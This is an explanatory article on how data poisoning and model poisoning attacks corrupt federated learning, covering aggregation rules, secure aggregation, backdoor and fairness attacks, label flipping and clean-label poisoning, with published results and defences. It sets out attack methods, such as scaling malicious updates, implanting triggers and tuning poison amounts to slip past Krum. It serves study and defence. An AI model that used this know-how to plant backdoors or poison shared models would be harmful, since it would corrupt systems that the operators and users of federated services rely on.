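# Data poisoning and model poisoning in federated learning: how the attacks and their threat models differ

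## How does a round of federated learning work, and where can a client corrupt it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate owners, such as phone users, hospitals or banks, without gathering the data in one place. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server merges everyone's changes into a new version of the model and sends that out for another round. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) gave the method its name and its standard algorithm. Users of federated learning include Google (next-word prediction in its Gboard phone keyboard), Apple (speech recognition in Siri) and WeBank, a Chinese online bank (credit risk), according to *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and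 colleagues, 2021).

The raw data never leaves its owner, so the server cannot inspect it. This lets a dishonest client corrupt either the data it trains on (data poisoning) or the model updates it sends (model poisoning). Many papers treat data poisoning as a variant of model poisoning, but whether that is right depends on how a training round works.

### One round

A participant in federated learning is a *client*, and the shared model is the *global model*. The model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, often millions of them. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, divide each round into five steps:

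1. The server selects *n* clients from the *N* that exist.
2. It sends them the current global model and a program that carries out the training.
3. Each client runs that program on its own data for a set number of *local epochs*, an epoch being one full pass through the data. The program works through small batches of examples and after each batch shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. At the end the client subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its *update*, a list of numbers as long as the model itself.
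4. The server combines the updates into one by means of an *aggregation rule*.
5. It adds the combined update to the global model, and a new round begins.

The standard aggregation rule is federated averaging. Let $w_t$ be the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ the set of clients in the round, $n_k$ the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $\Delta_k$ its update. In the form that Wang, Charles and colleagues (2021), in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization*, give, with dataset sizes as the weights, the new global model is

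$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k \Delta_k}{\sum_{k \in S_t} n_k}$$

This is a mean weighted by the number of examples each client holds, so every example counts equally and a client with 200 examples counts twice as much as one with 100. Some versions multiply the combined update by a server learning rate before adding it to the global model. The original algorithm in effect sets that rate to 1.

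Clients take many training steps between reports because phones upload slowly. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than when clients reported after every step. A client with 600 examples that trains for 20 epochs in batches of 50 makes 240 small adjustments to the model, but the server receives only their total, which doesn't show how the client arrived at it.

### Phones, hospitals and uneven data

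Most of the research covers two settings, and a single bad client matters far more in one than in the other. *Cross-device* federated learning runs on personal devices. Avent and colleagues put the typical population at a million to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in each round and 500 to 10,000 rounds in total. If a server draws 1,000 phones a round from ten million, for 1,000 rounds, the average phone takes part 0.1 times, so most never take part. The server also usually keeps no lasting identifier for a phone, so it cannot build a history of the phone's behaviour.

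In *cross-silo* federated learning, the clients are organisations, typically between two and a hundred. The server can identify each one, and nearly all take part in every round. One corrupt hospital among ten supplies a tenth of the updates in every round, whereas one corrupt phone supplies perhaps a thousandth of the updates in a single round.

In both settings, data differs between clients. Data is IID when all of it comes independently from one distribution, and client data is mostly *non-IID*. Avent and colleagues describe several kinds of difference. People write the same word with different slants and stroke widths. Some labels occur mainly in certain places (photographs of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos). The correct label for an input can vary between clients, since two people may finish the same sentence differently. Some clients also hold far more data than others.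 Experimenters usually reproduce only the uneven spread of labels, by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients according to label, so their results may not apply to the other kinds of difference.

Non-IID data makes poisoning harder to detect because honest clients send updates that point in different directions. A server that looks for unusual updates will flag many honest ones, and Wang and colleagues note that it is hard to tell a client with unusual data from a clever attacker. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) also lists uneven data among the conditions that make poisoning easier.

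### The two points of interference

In *data poisoning*, the attacker acts before step 3 by changing the client's examples or their labels, for instance by labelling every picture of a 7 as a 1. The training program is left unaltered and correctly computes an update from the corrupt data, so the attacker influences the update only indirectly. Avent and colleagues consider this the natural model for an adversary who can access the place where data is collected but not the software that processes it. Wang and colleagues point out that data poisoning can also happen without an adversary, since a faulty sensor or a careless labeller produces bad data too.

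*Model poisoning*, also called model update poisoning, happens between steps 3 and 4. The attacker chooses or alters the update that the client sends, regardless of the client's data. The client may train honestly and then multiply the resulting update, train with a different objective, or skip training and make up the numbers. An attacker can achieve the same thing by intercepting the update on its way to the server. Researchers often assume the worst case, a *Byzantine* client, which is a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, whether through malice or a fault.

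Under these definitions, the two attacks differ in whether the attacker changes the client's software. Modifying the training program, even just to run extra epochs, counts as model poisoning, whether or not the attacker also poisons the data. Neither definition covers corrupting the server or feeding misleading inputs to a finished model.

By step 4 the server can no longer see the difference, because it holds *n* lists of numbers and a list computed from flipped labels looks like any other. This is why Avent and colleagues class data poisoning as a special case of model poisoning.

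### Five ways to combine the updates

The success of either attack depends on the aggregation rule. *Robust aggregation* rules are designed to limit the effect of a minority of bad updates.

The *average* adds up the updates and divides by their number, or weights them by dataset size as in the formula above. It places no limit on how far one client can shift the result. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that averaging was the only aggregation rule in practical use.

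The *coordinate-wise median* takes each parameter separately, sorts the values that all the clients sent for it, and keeps the middle one. The combined update may therefore not match any single client's update.

The *trimmed mean* also works parameter by parameter. It sorts the values, discards the *m* largest and the *m* smallest, and averages the rest. *m* is the expected number of malicious clients, which in practice is a guess. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) gave the usual theoretical analysis of the median and the trimmed mean.

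*Krum* scores each whole update by the sum of its squared distances to its *n* − *m* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest score. Discarding every other client's update sharply reduces accuracy when data is non-IID. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 46.9% accuracy under Krum against 86.6% under the plain average. Multi-Krum, a variant that repeats the selection and averages the selected updates, reaches 86.2%.

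*Norm bounding*, or clipping, shrinks any update longer than a threshold τ to length τ without changing its direction, then averages all the updates. An update's length is its Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

### A round with ten clients

Suppose ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model that has a single parameter. For each of the nine honest clients, training on its own data raises the parameter by 1, so it sends an update of +1.

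The tenth client has flipped labels. Its software works properly, but the flipped labels lead it to compute an update of −1 instead of +1. Averaging this with the other nine clients' updates of +1 gives (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The model still moves in the right direction, but a fifth less far than it would if all ten clients had correct labels.

If the attacker controls the number itself, the tenth client can bring the average to any value *a* by sending 10*a* − 9. To make the average −1, it sends −19, and the model takes a full step backwards even though the other nine clients each sent +1. Clipping every update to size 1 turns the −19 into −1 and brings the average back to 0.8. The median is +1 whether the tenth client sends −1 or −19, because the fifth and sixth of the ten sorted values are both +1.

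| Aggregation rule | Tenth client sends −1 | Tenth client sends −19 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.8 | −1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean, *m* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Krum, *m* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Norm bounding, τ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The middle three rows make those rules look better than they are, because nine clients in perfect agreement make the tenth easy to exclude. If the honest updates ranged from 0 to 2, an attacker could send 0 every round and pull the result down without standing out. The median would also discard an update of −1 from an honest tenth client whose data really is unusual.

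The gap between the two attacks widens as more clients are sampled. With 1,000 clients in the round, one client's flipped labels lower the average from 1 to 0.998, a change too small to notice. An attacker who controls the update can still bring the average to −1 by sending −1,999.

When the server weights updates by dataset size, data poisoning gains some of the power that model poisoning gets from sending large updates. If the tenth client trains on 100 times as much data as each of the others, all of it flipped, and its update is still −1, the weighted average is (9 − 100)/109, or about −0.83. The attacker has almost reversed the model without changing the software. Clipping at 1 doesn't help, because the update already has size 1 and only its weight is excessive. Capping the number of examples each client may contribute at the honest clients' level brings the average back to 0.8, and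 Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend such a cap against data poisoning. The example understates the effect of a large dataset, because more data means more local steps, and in their experiments more flipped data also produced larger updates.

A model poisoner does not need the data to corrupt a round. Each client reports its own number of examples, $n_k$, to the server, so a client with altered software can claim 100 times as many examples as it has.

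### When the server receives only the sum

Everything in the table except the plain average requires the server to inspect individual updates, which many systems prevent because an update can reveal private data. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, give the example of a keyboard model with a parameter for each word. Only the parameters for words the user has typed change, so anyone who sees the update can tell which words those were. Federated averaging works without access to individual updates because it needs only the sum of the weighted updates and the sum of the dataset sizes.

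*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server those totals and nothing more. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts. If one client holds 1, the other holds −1 and they agree on 37, the server receives 38 and −38. Each looks random on its own, but together they add up to the true total, 0. The real protocol masks every entry of the update and does its arithmetic modulo a fixed large number. Phones can lose their connection, and a missing client would leave its partners' masks uncancelled. The clients therefore split the secrets behind their masks into shares and exchange them at the start, so that the remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. A second mask on every update protects a client that the server has wrongly counted as missing. The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues tolerates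 the loss of up to a third of the clients and, in their examples, less than doubles the amount of data each one sends. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) requires that the server recover the sum over the clients that remain and learn nothing else about any one client's contribution, even if it colludes with a limited number of clients.

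In the ten-client round, the server would now receive only the total, which would be 8 after data poisoning and −10 after model poisoning. Ten honest clients that each sent −1 would also produce −10. Because the server does not have the individual updates, it cannot take their median, and, as Wang and colleagues observe, it cannot trace a suspicious update to the client that sent it.

Bonawitz and colleagues designed their protocol to protect against a prying server and assumed that all clients follow the instructions. Poisoning attacks break that assumption to different degrees. One remedy is to have each client clip its own update before masking it. A client with flipped labels still runs the official program, so it will clip, but a client whose software the attacker controls can skip that step. The masks hide the omission from the server unless the protocol also requires proof of the update's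 size.

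## What is the attacker trying to damage?

The tenth client in the worked example was trying to degrade the whole model. Other attackers want errors only on inputs they choose. They need the model to keep working on everything else, because an operator would soon replace a model that failed everywhere.

An attacker can pursue the same goal through data poisoning or model poisoning. Lyu, Yu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Privacy and Robustness in Federated Learning* that a malicious client can stop the global model from converging or implant a backdoor in it, in either case by altering its data or its upload. Earlier work tended to pair each means with one goal. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) contrast their backdoor attack with "traditional" data poisoning, which they say aims to change a model's performance over large parts of the input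 space, and with Byzantine attacks, which aim to prevent convergence. But they also tried to implant a backdoor by both means. In a word predictor with 80,000 clients, the attacker needed 8 compromised clients to reach 50% accuracy on the backdoor through model poisoning, and 400 through data poisoning.

### Four kinds of goal

Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a goal by three attributes:

- **Security violation.** In an *integrity* violation, the attacker gets a crafted input past the model while the service runs normally for everyone else. In an *availability* violation, the model fails on unmodified inputs, so ordinary users suffer.
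- **Attack specificity.** An attack is *discriminate* if it aims at a particular set or class of inputs and *indiscriminate* if it aims at all or most of them.
- **Error specificity.** The error is *specific* if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer (a 7 read as a 1) and *generic* if any wrong answer will do.

An *untargeted attack* is an indiscriminate attack on availability, such as one that lowers accuracy across all of CIFAR10. Shejwalkar and colleagues study the generic version, in which the attacker doesn't care which wrong answers the model gives.

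A *targeted attack* aims to cause errors on specific inputs, such as ten particular CIFAR10 photographs. It can violate either integrity or availability, depending on the attacker's goal. Getting a bank's model to approve a fraudster's own ten transactions violates integrity, while getting it to refuse a rival's customers violates availability.

A *semantic backdoor* makes the model misclassify inputs that have a property the attacker chose. For example, the model might label cars with a racing stripe as birds. The attacker doesn't have to edit the digital image. Bagdasaryan and colleagues imagine an attacker who wants cars to classify a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Once the backdoor is in the shared model, every car that uses the model makes this mistake wherever the advertisement appears, with no further work by the attacker.

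An *artificial backdoor* needs a trigger that the attacker adds to the input, such as a small letter F. Shejwalkar and colleagues class it as indiscriminate, because the trigger works on any image, and as an integrity violation, because only someone who knows the trigger can use the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues consider it weaker than an ordinary adversarial example, which is an input altered to fool an unpoisoned model. Both require altering the input at the time of use, but the backdoor also requires poisoning the training.

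The boundary between the two kinds of backdoor isn't sharp. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to put black sunglasses on people in training photographs. The edit is digital, but anyone can produce the same trigger by wearing black sunglasses in front of a camera, even without knowing about the attack. The meaning of "targeted" also varies, as Lyu and colleagues count backdoors as targeted attacks, while Shejwalkar and colleagues treat the two as separate categories.

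Researchers have used both means for all four goals:

| | Untargeted | Targeted | Semantic backdoor | Artificial backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data poisoning** | Flipping the labels of every class | Relabelling one class as another | Labelling striped cars as birds | Stamping a fixed pixel pattern on images and relabelling them |
| **Model poisoning** | Little Is Enough | Bhagoji and colleagues' attack on a single image | Model replacement | Neurotoxin with a fixed pixel pattern |

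Shejwalkar and colleagues describe the two untargeted attacks. The label flip changes class *y* to class *C* − 1 − *y* when the number of classes, *C*, is even, and Little Is Enough adds a small amount of noise to every entry of the average honest update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say the single-image attack changes the model's answer for one randomly picked image. Their own attack, model replacement, scales up one client's update until the attacker's model replaces the global one. *Anomaly Localization in Model Gradients Under Backdoor Attacks Against Federated Learning* (2021) is the source of the striped cars example, in which the malicious clients only mislabel their images.

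Both artificial backdoors appear in Dao, Nguyen and colleagues' *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences. Neurotoxin is a way of training the malicious client so that the backdoor lasts longer. *BackFed* classifies fixed pixel patterns as data poisoning. The attack belongs in the upper row because stamping and relabelling the images needs only access to the data, but *BackFed*'s test of it doesn't quite fit there because the attackers also control the training program.

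### Measuring success

The damage from an untargeted attack is measured as the global model's test accuracy after training without the attacker minus its test accuracy after training with the attacker.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a targeted attack. Suppose a model recognises ten equally common classes, each with 90% accuracy, and an attacker makes it mislabel every example of one class. Overall accuracy falls only to 81%, and with a hundred classes it would fall only to 89.1%. Researchers therefore look at the *recall* of the attacked class, which is the share of its examples that the model labels correctly. In both cases, recall drops from 90% to zero.

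Recall counts all errors equally. If the attacker needs a specific error, a better measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of targeted or triggered inputs that the model classifies as the attacker wants. For example, a poisoned model might classify 100 pictures of a 7 as follows: 60 correctly, 25 as a 1 and 15 as something else. Its recall for 7s is 60%, but if the attacker wanted them classified as 1s, the attack success rate is only 25%.

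Backdoor attackers also want the model to stay accurate on the *main task*, its ordinary work on clean inputs, because a visible drop would give them away. Rance and Svoboda (2023), in *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning*, describe an attack without this restraint, which caused an obvious drop. One malicious client among ten tried to favour two of the ten CIFAR10 classes. The model kept 91.6% accuracy on those two but fell to 0.7% on the other eight, so its overall accuracy was 18.9%, compared with 91.0% without the attack.

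A single attack success rate can mislead because a backdoor grows during the attack and fades afterwards. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, arguing that a security hole is dangerous even if it is later patched. Dao and colleagues report three figures: the average rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest rate in any round, and the *lifespan*, which is the number of rounds after the attack stops during which the rate stays above 50%. A backdoor can score high on one and low on another. With a fixed pixel pattern on CIFAR10, the average over the last 30 rounds was almost the same under plain averaging (58.2%) as under the median (59.5%). The peak was higher under the median (90.9% against 70.5%), but the backdoor's lifespan was only 6 rounds, compared with 263 under plain averaging.

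A high attack success rate doesn't always come from poisoning, because some attackers optimise the trigger against the current global model. Dao and colleagues found that one such trigger, from an attack called IBA, fooled the CIFAR10 model up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update. The trigger was acting as an adversarial example, so a fair measure of the backdoor would subtract that starting rate.

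### A loss that nobody notices

A modest untargeted attack may go unnoticed for a long time. Shejwalkar and colleagues report that federated learning on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, reaches about 85% accuracy without an attack and between 78% and 82% with one, depending on the share of clients the attacker controls. They can measure the loss because they can train the model with and without the attacker. A company training a keyboard model has only one run, on data it cannot see, for a task with no reliable benchmark. If an attack lowered accuracy to 80%, the company would assume that was the best the task allowed. A competitor could profit from such an attack, since losing a few points of accuracy affects most of the service's users.

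The argument is strongest when the attacker is present from the first round. If the attack starts after the model has reached 85% accuracy, an operator that tracked accuracy can compare later results with that figure, and then only has to work out whether the users' data changed or somebody interfered.

### Why data poisoning suits backdoors better

Poisoned data is better at adding a backdoor than at lowering accuracy in general, mainly because the honest clients' training does less to counteract a backdoor. Rance and Svoboda observe that a backdoor usually adds behaviour for a trigger that is absent from honest data, so it does not conflict with the main task. For example, a client that stamps an F on its pictures and labels them as birds teaches the model to associate the F with birds. The honest clients have no pictures with that shape, so their updates do not directly correct the association.

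Rance and Svoboda contrast this with attacks on fairness, which do oppose the honest updates, and the same reasoning applies to untargeted attacks. A client with flipped labels trains on ordinary pictures, as all the others do, but their labels are correct. Its updates push the same parameters in the opposite direction from theirs, and theirs outweigh it because they are the majority.

A model poisoner can overcome the majority by sending a larger update or one that points in a more damaging direction. A data poisoner can only send an update that the training program could compute from some dataset. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function $f(x, y) = \max(x, y)$. Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no data will make the program compute a slope of −5, but a model poisoner can write −5 into the update directly. In their threat model, the data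 poisoner also never sees the global model. It corrupts the data once, before training starts, and cannot adjust it as the model changes, so the effect may soon fade. This matters less for a backdoor, because the same trigger and false label can be used in every round.

The advantage shrinks when the trigger is common. If honest clients have striped cars in their data, correctly labelled as cars, their updates will counteract the semantic backdoor just as they would counteract flipped labels.

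### Unfairness between groups

Some attackers make the model treat one group of people worse than another while leaving overall accuracy roughly unchanged. *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) suggests several motives, including skewing loan decisions for or against a group and discrediting the models that courts use. Because the attacker doesn't modify the victims' inputs, this is closest to a discriminate attack on availability.

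Researchers measure it by a gap between groups. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the shares of the two groups for whom the model makes a favourable prediction, such as "will repay". The *demographic parity* gap is

$$|p_0 - p_1|$$

The *equal opportunity* gap is the same difference, measured only among people whose true label is favourable, such as borrowers who repaid. On either measure, a gap of zero means perfect equality.

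Data poisoning and model poisoning can both widen the gap between groups. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested data poisoning on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting reoffending. A fifth of the clients were malicious and flipped the sensitive attribute, so that records from one racial group were labelled as the other. On non-IID data under federated averaging, the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.152 to 0.409, while accuracy fell only from 65.5% to 64.9%.

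Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, changed the training objective instead, which makes theirs a model poisoning attack. An honest client minimises its error $l(w)$ over the model's parameters $w$. The malicious one minimises

$$l(w) - \lambda M(w)$$

where $M$ is the fairness gap and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the gap gets. The first term keeps the model accurate and the second rewards unfairness. With one malicious client among ten on Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.371 to 0.443 and accuracy went up slightly, from 70.8% to 72.4%. The disguise failed when Kasyap and colleagues divided the data among clients by attribute instead of at random: the gap reached 0.591, but accuracy fell from 72.3% to 59.6%.

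Their headline claim is that the attack increases bias by up to 90%, but the absolute increase behind that figure is small. On the KDD dataset, under an aggregation scheme designed for fairness, the gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010 (one percentage point). They calculated the 90% by dividing the increase by the final value.

Meerza and Liu's results are weak evidence that model poisoning suits this goal better than data poisoning. They confined the malicious changes to neurons that contribute little to the main task. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the equal opportunity gap between men and women rose from 0.23 to 0.41 while accuracy fell from 91% to 88%. Two data poisoning attacks that they adapted from centralised training reached gaps of only 0.25 and 0.24, and reduced accuracy more. But neither was designed for federated learning, and the attribute flip of Li and colleagues did far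 better on different data. Meerza and Liu also give the share of malicious clients behind the 0.41 inconsistently, as 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another.

An attacker can also combine goals. Li and colleagues had some malicious clients flip attributes to harm fairness while others disturbed their updates to harm accuracy. In a second version, every malicious client did both. With median aggregation on non-IID COMPAS data, however, flipping attributes alone made the model fairer by one measure, reducing the equal opportunity gap from 0.194 to 0.139. Disturbing the updates alone left accuracy at about 65% but raised the gap to 0.262.

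Fairness scores should be reported with accuracy, because a model can score as fair by performing equally badly for every group. In one of the same tests, accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance, and the gap between groups was exactly zero. Li and colleagues therefore accept a fairness score only when accuracy exceeds 60% on COMPAS or 80% on Adult.

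## How does poisoned local data reach the shared model?

Altered examples harm the global model only if enough of the damage survives two steps, the client's own training and the server's aggregation.

### From a wrong label to a wrong update

An image classifier usually has one output per class and converts the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. Training on an example raises the output for its labelled class and lowers the others. Under cross-entropy, the standard error measure, the push on each output equals the target probability (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the others) minus the model's predicted probability.

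Suppose the global model assigns a 70% probability of "dog" to a picture of a dog. With the correct label, the push on the dog output is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the attacker relabels the picture as a cat, the target dog probability is 0 and the push is 0 − 0.7 = −0.7, more than twice as large in magnitude. The imbalance grows as the model improves. At 95%, the pushes are 0.05 and −0.95.

The program passes the loss gradients back through the model's earlier layers, adjusts the parameters and moves on to the next batch. By the end of local training, the false labels have influenced the whole update.

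Averaging then dilutes the effect. *Poison to Detect* (2025) gives the share of wrong labels across all the clients' data as

$$\beta_{\text{global}} = \sum_i \frac{|D_i|}{|D_{\text{total}}|}\,\beta_i$$

where the sum runs over the clients with flipped labels, $|D_i|$ is the size of client $i$'s dataset and $\beta_i$ is the share of its labels that are wrong. Take fifty clients with equal amounts of data and ten equally common classes. If five of the clients relabel all their dogs as cats, each has $\beta_i = 0.1$ and the global share is only 1%. But the errors all fall on one class, so one dog picture in ten now carries the label "cat".

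If a single program trained on all this data at once, the correct labels would outweigh the wrong ones. The model would settle on a 90% probability of "dog" for a typical dog picture, so it would still answer "dog". But in federated training, each client trains alone between reports. A malicious client has no pictures labeled "dog", so its program can keep lowering the dog output until local training ends.

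### The attacker's problem

Shejwalkar and colleagues state the untargeted version formally. Let $\theta$ be the current global model, $A$ the client's ordinary training algorithm and $D_p$ the poisoned dataset. The attacker looks for

$$\max_{D_p}\ \left\| \bar\Delta - f(\Delta', \dots, \Delta', \Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_{n'}) \right\| \quad \text{where} \quad \Delta' = A(D_p, \theta) - \theta$$

Here $\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_{n'}$ are the honest updates that the attacker can compute, for instance from the compromised clients' clean data, and $\bar\Delta$ is their average. The function $f$ is the aggregation rule, and $\Delta'$ appears once for each compromised client in the round. The attacker tries to maximize the distance between the poisoned aggregate and the honest average. In the earlier round with ten clients, flipped labels moved the average from 1 to 0.8, a distance of 0.2.

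The constraint on the right makes this data poisoning, because the attacker can choose only a dataset from which $A$ will compute $\Delta'$, not $\Delta'$ itself. Searching for the best dataset is slow, since testing each candidate means running the training. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite an earlier method that took about ten days to compute poison for part of MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, and the poison was still ineffective. A data poisoner also normally doesn't know $\theta$. For these reasons, Shejwalkar and colleagues did not look for the best dataset. They used flipped labels throughout, varying only the false label and the number of examples.

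### Which labels to flip, and how many

*Static* label flipping applies a fixed rule, such as relabeling every dog as a cat. *Dynamic* label flipping chooses a false label for each example separately. The attacker trains a *surrogate*, a stand-in for the global model, on the compromised clients' clean data, then gives each example the label to which the surrogate assigns the lowest probability. Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the label's probability, so a label with a probability of 0.001 produces a loss of 6.9, compared with 1.6 for a label with a probability of 0.2.

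Neither version was better on every dataset. The dynamic version also depends on a good surrogate. On FEMNIST, it did less damage when the surrogate's architecture differed from the global model's.

The number of flipped examples matters because it determines how far local training moves the model. Honest clients in the FEMNIST experiments had about 24 examples each and trained for five epochs in batches of ten, or about 15 steps. A client with 2,400 flipped examples takes 1,200 steps, all towards fitting false labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that as the amount of flipped data increased, both the length of the update and the resulting model's loss on clean data rose steadily. To get enough flipped data, they pooled the data of all the compromised clients and made more examples by adding random noise to existing ones.

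More flipped data produced a larger deviation against plain averaging and the trimmed mean. It also helped the attack against norm bounding, which does not change the update's harmful direction, but the attack then needed a high share of compromised clients, such as 10%.

Multi-Krum gives the attacker a reason to use less poisoned data. With 50 clients in a round, 5 of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distance from its 43 nearest neighbours. At most 4 of a poisoned update's neighbours can also be poisoned, so at least 39 are honest. A long update is far from all of them and scores badly. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum discarded most poisoned updates once the attacker used slightly more examples than the average honest client, and it accepted most of them only when the attacker used around ten. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore tried amounts between half and three times the honest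 average and kept whichever did the most harm.

A weaker attack can benefit the attacker even when the server doesn't use a robust aggregation rule. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (Shah and Ghosh, 2026) studies a model that generates images of a requested class. Flipping labels in its training data tends to make the model produce images of another class when asked for the target class. Malicious clients can strengthen the effect by giving the poisoned examples extra weight. The damage to the meaning of the images grew in proportion to the strength of the poisoning, while the deviation from the true distribution of the target class grew with the square of that strength. Cutting the strength to a tenth therefore leaves a tenth of the damage but only a hundredth of the deviation. Quality measures that ignore labels are unlikely to detect a deviation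 that small.

### An early study of label flipping

In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) tested what attackers could achieve by only relabelling their own data. They used CIFAR10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes, and divided each dataset at random among 50 clients, so the data was IID. In each of 200 rounds, five clients trained for one epoch and the server took a plain average. Between 2% and 50% of the clients were malicious and relabelled every example of one *source* class as a chosen *target* class.

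The table gives the loss of recall in the source class, in percentage points, averaged over ten runs.

| Flipped labels | 2% malicious | 4% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat (CIFAR10) | 0 | 3.2 | 7.9 | 25.4 | 49.5 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| Shirt to T-shirt (Fashion-MNIST) | −1.0 | 2.2 | 7.3 | 9.8 | 19.9 | 39.0 | 43.4 |
| Trouser to dress (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 40.3 | 45.4 | 42.0 |

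A single malicious client (2%) made almost no difference for these three pairs, although Tolpegin and colleagues describe the attack as effective even with a small share of malicious clients. When 40% of clients were malicious, the CIFAR10 model no longer recognised any dogs, even though most dog pictures in the system still had the right label. Overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, partly because a model biased towards "cat" gets more real cats right.

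In another set of results, the damage was largely confined to the source class, whose examples the attackers relabelled. Each of the three CIFAR10 attacks lowered that class's recall by about 6 points, while the eight classes not involved changed by at most 0.34 points in total. The unpoisoned model's errors don't reliably predict which pair of classes will make the most damaging attack. That model misclassified dogs as cats 200 times and aeroplanes as birds 16 times, yet relabelling aeroplanes as birds was often more damaging.

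When malicious clients took part only before round 75, the model recovered to roughly the recall of an unpoisoned one, although a few CIFAR10 runs needed 50 to 100 extra rounds. When they took part only from round 75 on, recall varied sharply between rounds, depending on how many of them the server had selected. If the last round included at least one malicious client, final source-class recall was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than if it included none.

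This makes the attack's success depend partly on chance. If 5 of the 50 clients are malicious and the server draws five at random, there is about a 58% chance that the last round includes none of them. An attacker can improve the odds by keeping its devices available. Google's Gboard, for example, trains only on phones that are charging and on WiFi, so a phone that stays plugged in all day competes with fewer honest ones. In simulations where the attacker controlled at least 10% of the clients and raised their chance of selection, source-class recall fell by more than 20 points.

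Tolpegin and colleagues' defence detects malicious clients by the push described above. A client that relabels dogs keeps lowering the dog output, while honest clients raise it for pictures of dogs. The server takes from each update only the parameters that feed the dog output in the final layer. It collects these over many rounds, puts them on a common scale and reduces them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. If the server doesn't know which class is under attack, it repeats the procedure for each class. When 2% to 20% of clients were malicious, their updates formed a visibly separate cluster.

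The method produces a plot but no decision rule, so it has no false-alarm rate. Tolpegin and colleagues tested it only against attackers that flipped every source-class label, and only on IID data. Where data is not IID, an honest phone whose owner has no dog would also send an unusual update for the dog output. The server also has to see individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. In *AntiFLipper*, Rahman, Hasan and colleagues (2025) tested a defence on both IID and non-IID data, including against attacks that vary over time. A protected routine on each client measures how accurately the global model predicts that client's own labels, and sends the accuracy to the server with the update. A client with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because its labels disagree with a good model. The defence assumes that the attacker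 cannot alter the routine, which is reasonable if the attacker controls only the data. Shejwalkar and colleagues used as many as 34,000 clients instead of 50, and argued that a data poisoner could realistically compromise about 0.1% of them, far below the shares in the table.

### Mislabelled copies and triggers

Label flipping is one form of *dirty-label* poisoning, which covers any attack that gives examples false labels. An attacker who wants a single input misclassified can add many copies of it to a client's data, all with the same false label. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji and colleagues tried this on Fashion-MNIST with ten clients in each round. Even 1,000 copies on the malicious client didn't make the global model misclassify the image. They attribute this to averaging with the other nine clients' updates, which scales down the malicious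 client's update, so the local model can learn the false label thoroughly without changing the global model's prediction.

Attacks that use trigger patterns are usually dirty-label poisoning too. The client stamps the trigger on some images and relabels them as the target class, but keeps other images clean and correctly labelled. Without the clean images, the model could reduce its training error by predicting the target class for everything. Including them means the model has to associate the target class with the trigger.

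### When the labels have to be right

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues consider dirty-label poisoning easier to detect because the examples visibly don't match their labels. *Clean-label* poisoning avoids this mismatch by changing only the inputs. According to *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020), attackers need it when some process certifies that each example belongs to its class, so they can't change the labels and must make edits too small to notice.

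Suppose the attacker wants the model to mistake one particular picture of a plane for a bird. The attacker takes a correctly labelled picture of a bird and adds a faint watermark. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) explains that the watermark brings the bird picture as close as possible to the plane picture. In practice, this means close in the model's internal representation, since a picture with nearly the same pixels would look like the plane. The edited picture still shows a bird, so it passes inspection. Training on it teaches the model to label that region of its representation "bird", including the plane picture that lies there.

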